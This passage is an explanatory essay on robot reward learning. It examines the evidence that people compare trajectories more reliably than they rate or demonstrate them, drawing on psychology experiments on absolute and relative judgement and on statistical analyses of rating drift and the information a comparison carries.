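# Why people are asked to compare robot behaviours instead of scoring or demonstrating them

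## The claim and the three kinds of feedback it concerns

In reward learning, a robot estimates what a person wants from what that person does or says. Engineers can instead write the robot's goal as a formula, but Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) observe in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that people usually struggle to specify directly everything they want a robot to do. Researchers can therefore ask users to score the robot's motions, to demonstrate good motions themselves, or to say which of two motions they prefer. Many researchers choose comparisons because they think people score motions unreliably and often demonstrate them badly, but can still tell which of two motions is better.

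Take a robot arm with seven joints. Its gripper has to reach a pad on the far side of a table, and a box stands in the way. Each attempt yields a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the arm goes through from start to finish. The literature writes a trajectory as ξ. Some trajectories suit the user better than others, and a reward function R expresses this by giving each trajectory a number for how good it is. A common form is a weighted sum:

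R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ)

Here φ(ξ) is a list of features, which are measurable facts about the trajectory, and w is a list of weights that represent how much the user cares about each feature. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses this form for a simulated Fetch robot, whose arm has to approach a target past an obstacle. The features are the arm's average and final distances from the target and its average distances from the table and the obstacle.

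Two features are enough for the pad and the box. Suppose the user loses 0.2 points for each centimetre between the gripper's final position and the pad, and gains 0.1 points for each centimetre of average distance from the box. Three attempts might then score as follows.

| Trajectory | Final distance from pad | Average distance from box | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wide detour, stops a little short | 5 cm | 25 cm | 1.5 |
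| B: skims the box, lands on the pad | 0 cm | 5 cm | 0.5 |
| C: skims the box, stops well short | 10 cm | 5 cm | −1.5 |

The user could not recite these weights, and the robot does not know them. It has to estimate them from her feedback.

### What the user does

To give a rating, the user watches one trajectory and grades it on its own, say 7 out of 10 for A. She has to decide how much the five-centimetre miss matters, how far the safe detour makes up for it, and what a 7 means. Another user with the same preferences might give the same trajectory a 4.

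A demonstration is a trajectory that the user produces to show the robot what to do. She can move the arm through the motion by hand (kinesthetic teaching) or steer it from a distance (teleoperation). Her equipment may limit what she can demonstrate. *Ergodic imitation* (2021) gives the example of using a joystick to control an arm with seven degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). A joystick that tilts in two directions cannot control all seven independently at once.

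Researchers usually infer a reward function from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes one version of the inverse method. The robot guesses a set of reward weights, computes the best behaviour under that guess, and then adjusts the weights so that the expert's trajectory outscores every behaviour it has computed so far. It repeats these steps until the fit is close enough. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) calls the assumption that people can supply near-optimal demonstrations fundamental to inverse reinforcement learning. If a user steers the robot wide of a box only because the joystick is clumsy, the robot may conclude that she cares a great deal about avoiding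 it.

For a comparison, the robot shows the user two trajectories, typically from the same starting position, and asks which is better. Each such question is called a query. Neither the user nor the robot has to produce a good motion at this stage. Bıyık and colleagues point out that comparisons among poor trajectories can reveal the true reward function, as long as the queries cover the range of features well.

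### How a robot interprets a comparison

If the user picks A over B, the simplest reading is that R(A) is greater than R(B). In the example, A ends five centimetres farther from the pad but keeps twenty centimetres farther from the box. Picking A therefore implies that a centimetre of clearance is worth more to her than a quarter of a centimetre of accuracy, which is consistent with the weights above, where it is worth half a centimetre. Each further answer narrows the range of weights that fit her answers.

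People also slip, or cannot make up their minds, so researchers treat the answer as a matter of probability. In the noisily rational model, people choose the better option more often as the difference in reward grows:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

The higher the rationality coefficient β, the more reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 1, a reward difference of 1, as between A and B, gives a 73% chance that the user picks the better trajectory. A difference of 3, as between A and C, raises this to 95%. If two trajectories are equally good, the user picks each 50% of the time, whatever β is. At β = 0 the user always chooses at random, and at β = 3 they pick A over B 95% of the time.

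Bıyık and colleagues write the formula without β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, and trace the model to earlier work, including Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) treats β as a person's level of expertise and notes that researchers often assume one fixed level for everyone. The formula contains only the product of β and the reward difference, so a careful user with mild preferences and a careless user with strong ones can give answers that look the same.

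The model is an assumption about people, and a robot can use it whether or not it is true. Under this model, calling comparisons reliable means claiming that β is high for the pairs users actually see. We can't tell from the formula whether β is high for those pairs, or whether the same user would have made smaller errors with a rating scale.

### The argument and the studies behind it

Bıyık and colleagues argue in their introduction that robot learning is short of labelled data and that people "cannot reliably assign a *success value*" to a trajectory, so researchers tend to fall back on demonstrations. But even experts have difficulty demonstrating the best trajectory when the robot has many degrees of freedom, when the system or its surroundings are uncertain, or when the experts have biased ideas of how a robot should operate. The paper therefore turns to comparisons, which its abstract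 says enable "reliable labeling". The claims about how well people score, demonstrate and compare are separate, so any of them could be false while the others are true.

The sentence on scoring has no citation. The only explanation given is that "it is not obvious what labels need to be assigned" to a given behaviour, so "reliably" could have at least two meanings. A user might give the same trajectory a 7 today and a 4 tomorrow, or she might give it a 7 every time even though that score does not reflect what she wants. An experimenter can detect inconsistent scores by showing the trajectory twice, but consistent, misleading scores are harder to detect because that requires some other way of knowing what she wants.

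The claims about demonstrations do have citations. For robots with many degrees of freedom, these are *Keyframe-Based Learning from Demonstration* (2012) by Akgun and colleagues and *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) by Losey and colleagues. Both groups propose easier ways to teach or steer a robot, so at least part of the difficulty may lie in the controls. For uncertainty, the citation is *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), in which Kwon and colleagues study robots that collaborate with people under risk. That task is quite different from demonstrating a motion on an arm. If risk distorts what people do, it might also distort how they compare two risky motions.

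Bıyık and colleagues support the point about cognitive bias with a driving study, *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017) by Basu and colleagues. They also cite it for the broader statement that people's preferences tend to differ from their demonstrations. Because a car has few controls, any problem with demonstrations there has little to do with the number of joints, and a better joystick would not fix it.

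The rest of the argument depends on people comparing behaviours reliably. The paper cites seven works when it introduces preference questions, but as examples of the approach, not as measurements of how reliably people answer. Its own experiments don't supply that evidence either. Most use simulated users who never err. In the one study with people, ten participants each answered 150 queries in a driving simulation and another 150 in a simulation where a robot tosses an object towards baskets. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving in the chosen scenario, but some participants were unsure how to compare tosses that fell between the baskets. Nobody rated or demonstrated anything, so the study shows that a robot can learn from comparisons, but not that it learns better from them than from ratings or demonstrations.

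Advocates of comparisons acknowledge that a comparison provides less information than a demonstration. A demonstration records what the user did at every time step, whereas a comparison yields a single choice between two whole trajectories. Bıyık lists this as an important limitation, and Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from preferences alone "very inefficient". The usual remedy is active querying, in which the robot chooses the query it expects to learn the most from.

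### Where the argument came from

An early version of the claim comes from work on swarms of small robots. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) argued that an expert can hardly act as one robot in a swarm, and usually does not know how each robot should behave for the swarm to succeed, but can still tell which of two behaviours is more suitable. They added that teacher and robot usually differ in their degrees of freedom, while any motion the robot shows is one it can perform. In both their 2011 and 2012 papers, however, a programmed rule stood in for the expert. In the 2012 paper, the preference method also needed more iterations to find the best policy. It took 15 on each of two problems, while inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert trajectory, took 2 on one and about 7 on the other. Akrour and colleagues described preference learning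 in that paper as "allegedly less demanding" for the expert, but in their undated poster *Interactive Robot Education* they called comparing the "least demanding alternative", without the hedge. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) similarly argued that an expert who cannot easily demonstrate a behaviour on a complex robot may still recognise it. They also warned that experts can find similar trajectories hard to compare and make mistakes, but they too used a program as the expert.

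These papers contrast comparisons with demonstrations and with designing a reward function, but none argues that people are bad at rating. Writing a formula in advance is a different task from grading a motion one has just watched. The claim about scoring appears in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which says that people have difficulty demonstrating some trajectories, such as the motion of an arm with many degrees of freedom or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and difficulty even in saying how much numerical reward an action or trajectory should get. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh made the argument in this form seven years later. Sadigh and colleagues also tested their method with real people.

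### What would test each premise

For robots with many joints, the relevant evidence comes from experiments in which people try to steer or guide an arm towards a known goal. Because the goal is known, the experimenter can measure the error directly. Varying the controls also helps, since a person who fails with a joystick may succeed when moving the arm by hand.

It is harder to test whether people demonstrate what they want. An experimenter can record a person's demonstration, play it back beside an alternative, and ask the person which they prefer. If they reject their own demonstration, it was poor evidence of what they want, but only if their comparison is right. The experiment assumes that comparisons are reliable, so it cannot also establish that they are.

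The claims about scoring and comparing need to be tested together. Evidence that ratings are noisy does not show that comparisons are better, because a user may compare two trajectories by grading each in her head and subtracting, which carries the noise in both grades into her choice. The most direct test is to have people rate and compare the same robot motions, then check how well each kind of answer predicts what they want. Statistical theory also shows that a slightly noisy score can carry more information than a clean yes or no. The kind of feedback developers collect in practice is weaker evidence about people's abilities, since a developer may pick a method because it is cheap. Psychologists have tested whether people judge one thing at a time less well than two side by side, but with much simpler material than robot motions.

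## Psychology experiments on absolute and relative judgement

Psychologists were studying how well people judge single items and pairs long before anyone used such judgements to teach robots, mostly with tones, weights, handwriting and small gambles. In an absolute judgement, a person places one item on a scale, while in a relative judgement, they decide which of two items has more of some quality. The experiments give good reasons to distrust scores, but they also show that people make predictable errors when choosing between two options.

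### How errors can cancel in a comparison

Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) gives a formula for how much of the error in separate judgements of two items remains when a person compares the items.

Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, started from the fact that people contradict themselves. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. He inferred that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time. Its scale value S is its most common impression, and its dispersion σ measures how widely the impressions scatter. On any occasion, the person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. The law connects how often she picks sample 1 with the distance between the two samples:

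S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the share of times she picks sample 1, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The square root is the spread of the difference between the two impressions. The correlation r measures how strongly the two impressions tend to err in the same direction.

Suppose two samples lie one unit apart in quality, and a judge's impression of each has a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation r between the two impressions is 0, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41 and she picks the better sample 76% of the time. If r is 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.63 and she picks the better sample 94% of the time.

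Thurstone attributes positive correlation between the two impressions to mood. A person who feels generous sees more merit than usual in both samples, so the difference between her impressions barely changes. If she graded one sample in a generous mood and the other in a severe one, the change of mood would change the difference. But a comparison is less noisy than a single grade only if the correlation is fairly strong. With equal dispersions, r must be above 0.5 for the difference to have a smaller spread than either impression alone.

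Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine sample makes its neighbour look worse and pushes r below zero. He thought this contrast was strong for lifted weights and shades of grey but slight for complex items such as handwriting and children's drawings, for which he considered it safe to set r to zero. He noted that experiments had yet to verify this view. A robot's motion is more like a child's drawing than a shade of grey, and if r is zero for motions too, no shared error cancels when a user compares them. The law explains how comparisons could be more reliable than scores, but r has to be measured to find out whether they are.

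The noisily rational model has almost the same form as Thurstone's law, but it uses a slightly different curve. Its β falls as the spread of the difference rises. Using one β for every pair assumes that all items have the same dispersion, as in Thurstone's simplest case. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of his papers, works through an example in which the dispersions differ. One gap in quality is two-thirds the size of another, yet people notice both 71% of the time, because the samples on either side of the wider gap are more ambiguous. A robot with a single β would estimate that the two gaps were equal.

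### How many levels people can identify

In an absolute identification experiment, the researcher might number ten evenly spaced tones from 1 to 10, play one, and ask the listener for its number. Stewart, Brown and Chater review decades of these experiments in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005). They credit Miller with drawing attention in 1956 to the puzzle that people are poor at identifying items they can easily tell apart in pairs.

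Researchers measure performance in bits. Correctly identifying a tone every time conveys one bit if there are two equally likely tones, two bits if there are four, and three bits if there are eight. As the researcher adds tones, the information in the listener's answers grows at first and then levels off. In Pollack's experiments on pitch, listeners never confused two or three tones but often confused five or more. The limit was about 2.3 bits, equivalent to identifying five tones perfectly. Stewart and colleagues collected similar limits for other qualities, and the last column of the table below converts some of them into numbers of levels.

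| Quality | Limit in bits | Levels identified perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a smell | 1.5 | 3 |
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.7 | 3 |
| Pitch of a tone | 1.6–2.3 | 3–5 |
| Loudness of a tone | 1.9–2.2 | 4–5 |
| Length of a line | 2.4–3.0 | 5–8 |
| Hue | 3.1–3.5 | 9–11 |
| Position between two marks | 3.2–3.9 | 9–15 |

Poor hearing does not explain the limit, and practice helps only a little. When Brown, Neath and Chater widened the range of a set of tones from 420–563 Hz to 363–652 Hz, listeners identified them hardly any better. Lacouture and Marley found that people could tell two neighbouring items apart almost perfectly when those were the only two in the set, but did considerably worse when the same two were part of a larger set.

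A ten-point scale offers more grades than people can use accurately for most simple qualities. This supports using a coarser scale more than it supports giving up scores, because a person who can distinguish five levels still conveys more than two bits with each answer, while a choice between two options conveys at most one.

### How earlier items change a score

Answers in these experiments also depend on what the person has just seen or heard. In Ward and Lockhead's study of loudness, listeners' answers leaned towards the previous tone, so they underestimated a tone that was louder than the one before and overestimated one that was quieter. Earlier tones had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Stewart and colleagues write that they know of no absolute identification experiment without strong effects of this kind. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*,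 they found them again when people only had to sort items into categories.

Their explanation is that people do not hold a lasting scale in memory. On this theory, every absolute judgement is a comparison with the previous item. A listener who has just learned that the last tone was number 6 and hears the next as two steps higher answers 8. An experiment by Luce and colleagues fits the idea. Listeners confused neighbouring tones least when each tone was at most one step from the last, and most when it was at least four steps away. This would be expected if listeners judge the jump between tones and small jumps are easier to judge.

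Brown, Marley and Lacouture objected in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007) that the theory does not predict how long people take to answer. They also found that people are more accurate after a large jump from one item to the next, which the theory seemed unable to explain without getting other results wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the theory does predict this when fitted to individual trials, although it underestimates the effect. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two further experiments as evidence against the theory. Stewart and Matthews defend it in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, but accept that people need lasting knowledge of the categories when items are unevenly spaced, as robot motions surely are.

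The dispute is about what causes sequence effects, which are real whichever side is right. When a user gives a motion 7 out of 10, the score may partly reflect the motion shown before it. The order of the motions is known, so a learning method could correct for this, but one that treats each score as independent will not.

Purks and colleagues sorted listeners' answers by the previous tone and found that it shifted the boundaries between response categories but did not change how well listeners told the tones apart. If the same happens with robots, a user sees the motion as clearly as before but changes her mind about what counts as a 7. Her scores could then drift over a long session or when her mood changes. A direct comparison uses no boundary between a 6 and a 7, so this kind of drift cannot affect it. Applying this argument to robots takes fewer extra assumptions than applying the other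 laboratory arguments for comparisons.

People also anchor their scores to the best and worst items they know of. Braida and colleagues suggested that listeners count steps from the two ends of the range, which would explain why they identify the highest and lowest tones more accurately than those in the middle. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) argue in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* that 590 and 610 on a business-school entrance test seem further apart to someone who thinks scores run from 550 to 650 than to someone who thinks they run from 400 to 800. A user who has seen only clumsy robot motions may give the first decent one a 9, leaving little room to score better ones higher.

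### When choices go round in a circle

A person whose choices follow a reward function cannot consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because the function gives each trajectory a single number. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed options to produce this kind of circular preference in people.

Tversky used five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each one after that offered a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble's card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as a coloured sector of a disc, so small differences in chance were easy to overlook. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the 8 whose early choices suggested the pattern he was looking for. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times.

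Six of Tversky's eight students made circular choices, and the pattern was statistically significant on his test for five of them. One student chose each gamble over the next one on the list between 75% and 85% of the time, but chose the last gamble over the first 85% of the time. Another said afterwards that he went for the bigger prize if the chances of winning looked similar, and for the better chance if they were far apart. When the students learned what transitivity meant, they were almost certain that their own choices were transitive, with no such circles.

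The same method would produce circular preferences between robot motions. Suppose a user cares most about how close the robot lands to the pad, but when two motions differ by 2 cm or less, she picks the one that stays farther from the box.

| Trajectory | Final distance from pad | Average distance from box |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 cm | 5 cm |
| Y | 2 cm | 10 cm |
| Z | 4 cm | 15 cm |

She prefers Y to X and Z to Y, because in each pair the landings seem equally good and the one she prefers has better clearance. But she prefers X to Z, because a 4 cm difference in landing is too large to ignore. No reward function fits all three answers, even though she made no mistakes and applied a sensible rule throughout.

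It is uncertain how often people really have intransitive preferences. Tversky selected his participants and designed his gambles to study the pattern, and he did not claim that preferences are intransitive in general. When he gave a shorter test to 36 new students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he widened the differences in chance. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy over his statistics to an analysis that did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. *Risky decision making* suggests that people may also switch between several orders. Someone who changes her mind between sessions can be consistent within each session and still appear intransitive when an experimenter pools her answers. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober,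 in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), reanalysed data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was lacking. But Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed new lotteries and report that intransitive cycles can be the most common pattern, even after considering explanations based on consistent but noisy preferences.

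Circular choices therefore seem to arise from particular sets of options. The critics' explanation would not help a robot much either, since a user who changes her mind between sessions has no single reward function for it to find. The noisily rational model cannot represent circular choices or a change of mind, and would treat both as random error.

### When the answer depends on the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to judge the same gambles in two ways. One typical pair offered a 99% chance of winning $4 (and a 1% chance of losing $1) or a 33% chance of winning $16 (and a 67% chance of losing $2). Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the gambles in each pair. About an hour later, they saw the gambles one at a time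 and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

Whenever they chose the safer gamble, 127 of the students (73%) asked a higher price for the riskier one. These reversals contradict utility theory, which predicts that people will put a higher price on the gamble they chose. It was rare for students to choose the riskier gamble and ask more for the safer one, and 144 never did. Students who made reversals rated their preferences as just as strong as other students did, so indifference does not explain the result. Reversals were less frequent when people named a buying price. When 14 students played for real money, they still put a higher price on the riskier gamble in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among casino customers in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

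Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to anchoring. A person who sets a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually not by enough. A choice offers no such starting point. This explanation applies to prices in particular, so the reversals are not clear evidence against scores. In earlier work, they had found that ratings of attractiveness, like choices, depend mainly on the chance of winning. A user who scores a robot out of 10 is doing something closer to rating than to pricing. The experiment also does not show whether the choice or the price is closer to what a person wants.

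People also saw the gambles in pairs when choosing but singly when pricing. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) kept the response the same and varied only whether people saw the options together or singly. He asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary tended to offer more. This difference was not significant by itself, but the change in relative offers between the two conditions was significant.

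In a second experiment, which gave a clearer reversal, 112 students set salaries for two programmers. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the required language, while the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Hsee and colleagues give the mean salaries in their review.

| Candidate | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
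| 10 programs, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Hsee argues that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew what a 4.9 was, but few could say whether 70 programs was a lot. Those who saw one candidate relied on the grades, while those who saw both could tell that 70 was far more than 10. The reversals between prices and choices may have a similar cause. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports that people's preference between risky and safer gambles depended on whether they saw the gambles separately or together, both when they chose and when they set prices.

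In the programmer experiment, either group could be right, since an employer may reasonably care more about grades. Hsee (1998) found a case where the people who judged items alone were plainly wrong. They valued a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware above a set that contained the same 24, another 7 intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated this group of studies and described their replication as mostly successful. A conference talk on the replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), reports that, with 403 participants, the error in separate judgements appeared in all three studies. The effects were 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the originals. There was weaker evidence that people prefer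 the fuller option when they see both, although this had seemed the more obvious result.

### Tones and gambles compared with robot motions

Hsee's explanation carries over to robots fairly easily. Few users know whether an average clearance of 15 cm is generous for a robot arm, but they can see that one motion passes closer to the box than another. A user who rates motions one at a time may therefore lower a motion's score for a visible jerk and overlook its clearance, even if she cares more about clearance. The effect is probably smaller than in Hsee's experiments, where each person in the separate groups saw only one item. Hsee and colleagues point out that people who judge items one after another remember the earlier ones and compare them. A user who has rated thirty motions has some idea of what normal clearance looks like, and showing her a few good and bad examples at the start might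 teach her the same thing.

The limits on identification are harder to apply to robot motions. The tones in those experiments differed in one quality, and each had a correct number, which participants typically learned after answering. Nobody can tell a user the correct score for a motion. Motions also differ in speed, smoothness, clearance and accuracy, and people can identify more items when the items vary in more ways. Pollack and Ficks varied six properties of a sound and had listeners judge each one separately. The listeners' answers carried 7.2 bits, enough to distinguish about 150 categories, although they judged each property less accurately than they would have alone. A single overall score or a single choice discards most of that detail. Scoring speed, smoothness and clearance separately might keep more of it.

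Having many qualities also makes comparisons harder. Tversky's circular preferences require at least two qualities that favour different options, and most pairs of robot motions differ in this way. Two shades of grey leave little to weigh up, but a user comparing a fast, jerky motion with a slow, smooth one has to decide how much smoothness matters relative to speed, just as she would when scoring them.

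Long behaviours are also harder to compare. A person can see two lines at once, but she cannot attend closely to two thirty-second videos that way. If she watches them in turn, she compares the second with her memory of the first and may lose some of the advantage of seeing them together. People also tend to neglect how long an experience lasts, which *General Evaluability Theory* attributes to the same difficulty of judging a quality in isolation. A user might barely notice that a motion took twenty seconds until she sees another that took ten.

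In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone writes that his law ideally applies to one observer who judges each pair several hundred times. A robot usually asks a user about each pair only once, so it cannot measure how much that user's impressions vary and has to estimate β from other pairs or other people.

Even a reliable comparison may not show how a user will judge a robot's behaviour when she sees it on its own. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, by Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, recounts Hsee and Zhang's 2004 argument that people often choose between options side by side but then live with only one of them. A slight wobble in the robot's arm may decide the user's answer when she compares it with a smoother motion, but she may not notice the wobble once the robot is working in her kitchen with no smoother arm beside it.

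## What statistics says about scores, comparisons and demonstrations

The strongest laboratory evidence against ratings shows that people's standards drift, so a 7 today may not mean what a 7 meant yesterday. We can use basic probability theory to calculate how much information a robot loses to this drift, and how much it loses by asking for comparisons instead.

### What drift costs

Suppose two robot motions have true qualities of 5 and 6 on a user's own scale. Each time she judges a motion, her impression differs from its true quality by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Her standards also shift between sessions, which adds the same random offset, with a standard deviation of 2, to every score she gives within a session.

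If she rates the two motions in separate sessions, the difference between her scores averages 1, but four independent errors go into it. Her two judgements contribute a variance of 1 each and the two sessions contribute 4 each, so the total variance is 10 and the standard deviation is 3.16. The better motion gets the higher score only 62% of the time. If she watches both motions side by side, the same offset affects both impressions and cancels. The variance falls to 2, the standard deviation to 1.41, and she picks the better motion 76% of the time. (In Thurstone's terms, the shared offset gives her two impressions a correlation of 0.8.)

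| What the user does | Standard deviation of the difference | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Rates the motions in separate sessions | 3.16 | 62% |
| Does the same, but also rates one reference motion in each session | 2.00 | 69% |
| Rates both motions in one session | 1.41 | 76% |
| Compares them side by side | 1.41 | 76% |

The user would have to rate each motion in five sessions for the averaged ratings to match one comparison. But two ratings from the same session do as well as a comparison, because the offset cancels when the robot subtracts one from the other. The second row shows a way to partly correct ratings from different sessions. The user scores the same reference motion in each session, and the robot subtracts that score from that session's other scores. If she scores the reference four times per session instead of once, the figure rises from 69% to 74%.

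Without drift, comparisons lose their advantage, and ratings have the advantage of also showing how far apart the motions are. If a third motion had a quality of 9, she would prefer it to the motion of quality 5 in 99.8% of comparisons and to the motion of quality 6 in 98%, so a single comparison would almost certainly give the same answer in both cases. The difference between two ratings would be about 4 in the first case and 3 in the second, give or take 1.4.

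Fisher information, the usual measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown number, can be used to compare what the robot learns from comparisons and ratings. If the robot knows how noisy the user is and there is no drift, it needs about 1.9 comparisons to learn as much about a gap of 1 as it would from one pair of ratings. For a gap of 4 it needs about 44, because her answers hardly ever vary. Enough drift reverses the result for small gaps. When the gap is 1, a comparison and a pair of ratings from separate sessions are equally informative if the session offset has a standard deviation of about 0.94. Above that, the comparison is more informative. The choice between comparisons and ratings therefore depends on how much users drift, which an experimenter can measure, and on whether the robot needs to know the size of the gap or only its direction.

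### When comparing beats scoring

Comparisons can beat scores only if people make different errors when they compare than when they score. If the errors were the same, scores would be at least as informative, because anyone who has them can sort them to get every comparison, and processing data cannot add information. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) makes this point and uses the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether the errors are the same.

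Researchers ran seven tasks with 100 workers each and randomly assigned every worker to score the items or compare them in pairs. They turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items a worker had scored higher. Five tasks had correct answers. For the other two, rating advertising taglines and the relevance of search results, they counted how often workers disagreed.

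| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
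| Search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, though by only two to four percentage points in four of them. Slow drift can't explain the larger gaps for circles and piano notes. The scores in each converted pair came from the same worker on consecutive questions, so a slowly changing offset would have cancelled. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. But rounding may explain some of the gap, because a worker who gave two circles the same round number created a tie, and each tie counted as half an error.

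The times cover a whole task, and the comparison version grouped the questions into pairs, so workers may have finished it sooner because they had fewer answers to give. The results also changed between versions of the work. In the earlier *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), by Shah, Parekh and colleagues, the error for scored city distances was 46%, not the 20% reported later, and comparing did slightly better than scoring on taglines. The two methods performed about equally on taglines, which are the closest of the seven tasks to judging a robot's style because workers had to weigh originality, clarity and relevance.

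Fewer errors per answer do not guarantee a better final estimate, since each comparison says less. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out the error that remains when the best available method estimates the quality of d items from n answers, in the worst case. With evenly spread scores, the average squared error per item is

σ_c² d / n

where σ_c is the standard deviation of the noise in a score. With evenly spread comparisons it has the same form, σ_o² d / n, multiplied by a constant that depends on the comparison noise σ_o and on B, the largest distance of any item's quality from the average. Comparing therefore wins if σ_o is small enough relative to σ_c, and the threshold is the same for ten items as for a thousand.

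They could not say exactly where the threshold lies, but their 2014 paper limits the constant to between 0.0008κ and 5/κ², where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If B and σ_o are both 1, κ is about 0.022 and the upper limit is about 10,000. Scores must then be about 100 times as noisy as comparisons before the theorem guarantees that comparing is better, and less than a two-hundredth as noisy before it guarantees that scoring is better. Any realistic case falls between the two, so the theorem shows what the choice depends on but doesn't settle it for a real robot.

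In a more useful test, Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the items' true values from their answers. The estimates from comparisons had about half the squared error of those from scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and slightly less for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where comparing had reduced the errors least, scores gave slightly less error (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons gave the better ordering in all three tasks. They recommend a pilot study on items with known answers to measure both kinds of noise, which is harder for robot motions because they have no known answers.

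### What a comparison cannot carry

A choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit of information. A ranking of k trajectories gives up to log₂ k! bits, which is 2.6 for three trajectories, 4.6 for four and 21.8 for ten. A score out of ten gives up to 3.3 bits, although people rarely use ten levels accurately. Noise reduces all these figures. In the drift example, a side-by-side comparison is right 76% of the time and gives about 0.2 bits of information on which motion is better. The order of two ratings from separate sessions is right 62% of the time and gives less than 0.05 bits.

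Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, measured how much a choice reveals about which option is better and about how large the difference is. The data came from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. People averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the widest gaps, so the time they took carried 0.035 bits about the size. A robot that records how long its user hesitates could therefore recover some of the missing information about size. However, judging angles is much simpler than judging motions, and a user might hesitate for other reasons.

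Some differences between reward functions have no effect on the answer to any comparison, so no number of comparisons can reveal them. Statisticians call a reward function identifiable if enough data would single it out, and comparisons fail to do this in several ways.

Comparisons don't show how good a behaviour is in absolute terms. If we add 100 to the reward of every trajectory, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the answers. A user who sees two motions that both hit the box can choose the gentler one, but the robot cannot learn from her choice that neither is acceptable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same limit for any model of this kind and adds that data can reveal only the parts of a reward function that affect differences between the options shown. If both motions in every query pass equally far from the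 box, the robot learns nothing about how much that distance matters.

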